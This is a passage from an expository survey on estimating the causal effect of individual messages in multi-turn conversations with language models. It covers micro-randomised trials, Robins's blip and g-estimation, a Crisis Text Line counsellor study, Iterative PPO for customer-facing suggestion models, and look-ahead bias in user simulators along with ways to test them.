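Randomisation also removes the need to find two identical histories, because it makes the groups comparable on average and lets the analyst average the effect over all histories. Fresh and Shin point out that this average depends on how common each kind of history is. Asking helps patient users by 0.1 and impatient ones by 0.3, so its average effect is 0.2 when the two are equally common but 0.14 when 80% of users are patient. Fresh and Shin also suggest estimating separate effects for groups of similar histories, such as civil and hostile ones. Broad groups contain more data but mix conversations in which the same message may work differently.

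The estimate covers only the histories at which the program randomised. A company would probably not randomise after a customer reports that the router is smoking, so its experiment would provide no evidence about what to write then.

### Trials that randomise the same person many times

Medical researchers have run experiments of this kind for years. Fresh and Shin compare their design with sequential multiple assignment randomised trials, which randomise each patient at several stages and let later treatments depend on the patient's response to earlier ones. Those trials often aim to find the best overall treatment plan, whereas Fresh and Shin want to isolate the effect of a message.

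A micro-randomised trial randomises far more often. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) describes trials that decide by chance, hundreds or thousands of times per participant, whether to deliver a message. In HeartSteps, an example in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), each participant had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 in all. The outcome was the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision point. The analysis can use the step count from the 30 minutes before to predict the outcome, which reduces noise in the same way as a baseline.

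These trials estimate a causal excursion effect, the effect of departing from the trial's own policy at one decision point. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) stresses that the effect depends on that policy, because earlier treatments follow the trial's randomisation on both sides of the comparison. A positive effect means that using a treatment more often in that situation would improve on the trial's policy, but using it every time may not be best. For example, asking one clarifying question may help a conversation even though asking five in a row would drive the user away.

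Researchers have begun to use the design with language models. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a program randomly chose each day which of five systems would write a participant's motivational message. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the excursion framework to a training tool and measures outcomes immediately after each treatment, which it describes as the most common practice. Immediate outcomes suit step counts better than conversations. A clarifying question may draw a grumpy reply and still help the user get a working connection. The framework also allows delayed outcomes, but these are more affected by chance events after the message.

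### Robins's blip and the advantage

The biostatistician James Robins developed a family of methods, called structural nested mean models, for treatments that doctors give repeatedly and adjust as the patient changes. Their basic quantity is the blip, the effect of one treatment at one time when a fixed policy π chooses all later treatments. For a conversation, with m₀ as a reference message,

γ(h, m) = E[Y(h, m, then π) − Y(h, m₀, then π) | h, m].

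If the model's choice is as good as random given the history, this equals Q(h, m) − Q(h, m₀). Syrgkanis and Zhan call the blip analogous to the advantage. The two differ only in their zero point, since the blip compares a message with the reference and the advantage compares it with the policy's average:

A(h, m) = γ(h, m) − Σₘ′ π(m′ | h) × γ(h, m′).

In the running example, if answering at once is the reference action, asking has a blip of 0.2 and answering has a blip of 0. A policy that asks half the time has an average blip of 0.1, so the advantages are +0.1 for asking and −0.1 for answering, as before.

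The usual estimation method, g-estimation, works backwards from the last turn. The analyst first estimates how much each message at that turn changes the outcome, then adjusts every outcome to what it would have been, on average, if π had chosen the last message. Suppose π always offers a phone call after a refusal, and offering a call raises the success rate by 0.1 compared with sending the general list. A chat that failed after the list then counts as 0.1 instead of 0, and one that succeeded counts as 1.1 instead of 1. The analyst uses these adjusted outcomes to estimate the effects one turn earlier, and so on back to the opening.

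Comparing conversations in which the model wrote the same later messages would not work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such comparisons are generally invalid when later treatments respond to conditions that earlier treatments helped create. They have the same problem as matching on the user's reply.

Another version of the model assumes that every treatment after the current one follows the best possible policy. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) describes this version and a related method that estimates regret directly. Some researchers think people use the same kind of regret when they judge decisions.

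These methods are attractive because they require a model only of the difference a message makes, not of everything else that affects the outcome. But the difference must have a known form. Syrgkanis and Zhan assume it is a weighted sum of chosen features of the history and the treatment. Choosing features is harder for free-text conversations than for medicine, where a doctor can list doses and blood readings, because someone has to decide which features of the conversation determine whether a question will help.

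If a developer keeps updating the model while collecting data, the precision of the data changes over time, which can make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow or too wide. Syrgkanis and Zhan derive weights that correct for this. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value almost exactly as often as they should.

### What a counselling service could learn without randomising messages

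Sometimes nobody can randomise the messages. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied Crisis Text Line, where volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. They asked whether the service should give more conversations to counsellors with particular habits, such as a positive tone. Their data covered the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors.

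Zhang and colleagues had to address two biases. First, counsellors choose their shifts, and people who write at night may have different problems from those who write in the afternoon. The service assigns conversations at random within a shift, so the researchers compared counsellors only within the same shifts. Second, what a counsellor says depends on how the conversation is going. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after someone thanks them, for example, so the phrase is correlated with good outcomes without causing them. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in half of the conversations and the outcomes in the other half.

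The corrections removed some apparently strong effects. Conversations that reached a proper close averaged 28.4 messages, compared with 20.0 for those in which the texter stopped replying. But stopping early itself makes a conversation shorter, and counsellors who usually had longer conversations showed no significant advantage after both corrections. The apparent benefit of a positive tone also came largely from circumstances. Even after these corrections, counsellors who wrote longer messages, or whose wording stayed closer to the texter's, tended to get better ratings.

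The remaining effects were small. A model trained on these habits picked the counsellor with the better future ratings in 56.6% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. When the outcome was proper closes instead of ratings, it was right in 50.8% of pairs.

A company that randomly assigns customers to several versions of a chat model could use the same split, measuring each version's habits in some conversations and its results in others. Comparing the versions would help the company choose one, but would not show which message to reinforce. A counsellor who writes long messages may also listen better, and telling other counsellors to write more would not make them better listeners.

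### Turning a long conversation into single turns

*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on real conversations without weighting by probabilities or rerunning the conversations. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a policy-gradient algorithm widely used for single replies. The researchers, who work at Meta, want to train a model that suggests messages for a business to send to a customer. The outcome is 1 if the customer agrees to what the business wants, such as a purchase, and 0 otherwise.

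Each round has four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record a large batch of conversations.
2. Label every model turn with the outcome that eventually followed, discounted for delay.
3. Train a network to predict this label from the history and the turn. Its prediction estimates Q(h, m).
4. Run ordinary single-reply PPO on the recorded histories, with the network as the reward model.

The new policy then goes into the next round. In step 4, the model can write several messages for the same history and the network scores them all, so its scores substitute for the continuations that no real customer could provide.

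Jiang and colleagues prove that this is enough to improve whole conversations. If the new policy's messages have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's after every history, the new policy's expected outcome is at least as good. In the running example, raising the share of questions from 50% to 80% raises the expected outcome from 0.60 to 0.66. The reasoning is the same as in the formula behind MTPO.

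The labels contain as much luck as whole-conversation credit does, since every turn of a failed chat gets a 0. The network averages over that luck because its input excludes everything after the turn. Across many conversations, its prediction for the opening question reflects both the customers who answered and those who refused. Its input for the general list already includes the refusal, so the refusal no longer counts against the list.

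This works only if the network learns the differences between messages, but learning them reduces the training error only slightly. In the running example, a network that ignored the first message and always predicted 0.6 would have an average squared error of 0.24, and learning the message's correct effect would lower this only to 0.23. A network can therefore predict outcomes well and still give PPO a poor training signal, which is a reason to prefer methods that model the difference directly.

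Jiang and colleagues also warn that if the deployed model nearly always writes the same thing after a given history, the network has no basis for evaluating anything else. They suggest collecting data with a more varied policy, for instance by randomly instructing the model to change its tone, length or use of emoji. The estimates must then correct for a different policy having written the later turns. A second theorem guarantees improvement when the network has errors, but only if they are small enough.

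The business user may edit or reject a suggestion. The model's sampling makes the effect of a suggestion measurable, but the effect of the message the business finally sends is harder to measure, because someone who rewrites a suggestion may know things about the customer that aren't in the chat.

The paper supports Iterative PPO only with these proofs and contains no experimental results, although the researchers were testing their model on live traffic when they wrote it in November 2025. They object to REFUEL because it needs two continuations of every history, which a real business can't supply. The objection is fair, but REFUEL has at least shown gains in experiments with simulated users.

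### Simulators that know how the conversation ends

Simulated users make branching, repeated replies and shared draws possible again, but they replace the people the model is supposed to help. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, examine a common way of building such simulators from real records. A language model reads each finished conversation and labels the user, for example as "easily frustrated", and the developer trains a simulator to produce the user's messages given that label. But the user may have become frustrated because the old assistant was unhelpful, and a simulator given this label will keep complaining to a better assistant.

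They call this look-ahead bias and illustrate it with a shop assistant that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labelled "made a purchase". A new assistant that always recommends the first item would make a sale 80% of the time with real customers, but only 50% of the time with the simulator.

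The consequence for assigning credit is worse than an inaccurate average. A simulated customer with the purchase label buys whichever item the assistant recommends, and one without it buys neither. If a developer branches the conversation and keeps the label fixed, the two recommendations always produce the same outcome. The comparison therefore misses the real effect of 0.6, however many conversations the developer simulates.

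The label breaks the earlier rule for baselines because the assistant's messages may have influenced it. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose using only traits that were fixed before the conversation, or having the simulator update the user's state at each turn from the history so far. They also suggest giving the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so it can learn how a label's meaning changes from one assistant to another.

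They also prove that the mismatch can compound. They consider the ratio of each reply's true probability with the new assistant, given the label, to its probability in the simulator. If this ratio has a variance of at least η at every turn, the product of the ratios over T turns has a variance of at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is about 1.6 after ten turns.

To look for such instability, they trained simulators on conversations with some shopping assistants and tested the simulators with four other assistants. The table gives the variance in the total number of words a simulated user wrote, divided by the same variance for real users, so a value of 1 means the two variances match.

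| Simulator | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation | 1.76 | 2.36 | 3.52 | 4.89 | 7.19 |
| Same, with the assistant's instructions | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
| State updated at each turn | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Updated state and the assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

Word counts are only a proxy, so the table shows that the standard simulator behaves more erratically as conversations get longer, but not how often it would pick the wrong message. Its average word counts were also inaccurate. With a terse assistant, it wrote 25.4 words per turn, while real users wrote 11.7 and the simulator with both remedies wrote 11.8.

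On general chat data, updating the state at each turn cut the average length of simulated conversations from 7.37 turns to 4.78, close to the 4.31 of real users. The share of conversations in which simulated users refined their requests step by step rose only from 28.7% to 30.2%, well below the 48.4% for real users. A simulator without look-ahead bias can therefore still imitate people poorly.

Simulators are themselves difficult to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or treating dissatisfaction with the old agent as a permanent trait. None of four existing sets of tests detected more than six of the faults, and all four missed simulated users that favoured one agent. The researchers' own tests detected all ten. When they applied these tests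 to six simulators, using 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three measures: ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and preserving each individual's goals and character.

### Whether simulated practice helps real people

The study by Suh and colleagues showed that training with a simulator can help real users despite these faults. People preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real messages over one trained with a role-playing simulator 57% of the time. Using a larger model for the simulator trained on human messages significantly improved results on a benchmark built from real conversations, but using a larger model for the role-playing simulator did not. Greater fluency alone apparently doesn't make a simulated user more useful.

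The study with people covered only writing tasks and a small assistant with 3 billion parameters. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants, chose one and continued from it. Both replies followed the same history, so differences in earlier user replies could not favour either assistant. But the choices show only which next reply people preferred, so they don't establish which assistant would have produced the better result if it had handled the whole conversation.

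Suh and colleagues also give their simulators a goal that a language model summarised from the complete recorded conversation. If the user formed that goal only in response to the old assistant, it could leak into the simulation in the way Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. However, a broad aim such as writing a blog post probably depends less on the assistant than a mood does.

A developer with access to live traffic could test whether a simulator reproduces the effect of asking a clarifying question on success, which training needs to estimate. The developer would randomise between asking and answering for a small share of real users, estimate the effect from the recorded probabilities, and run the same comparison in the simulator. If asking raises success by 20 points with real users but only 2 points with simulated ones, the simulator gives clarifying questions too little credit, even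 if its messages sound natural.
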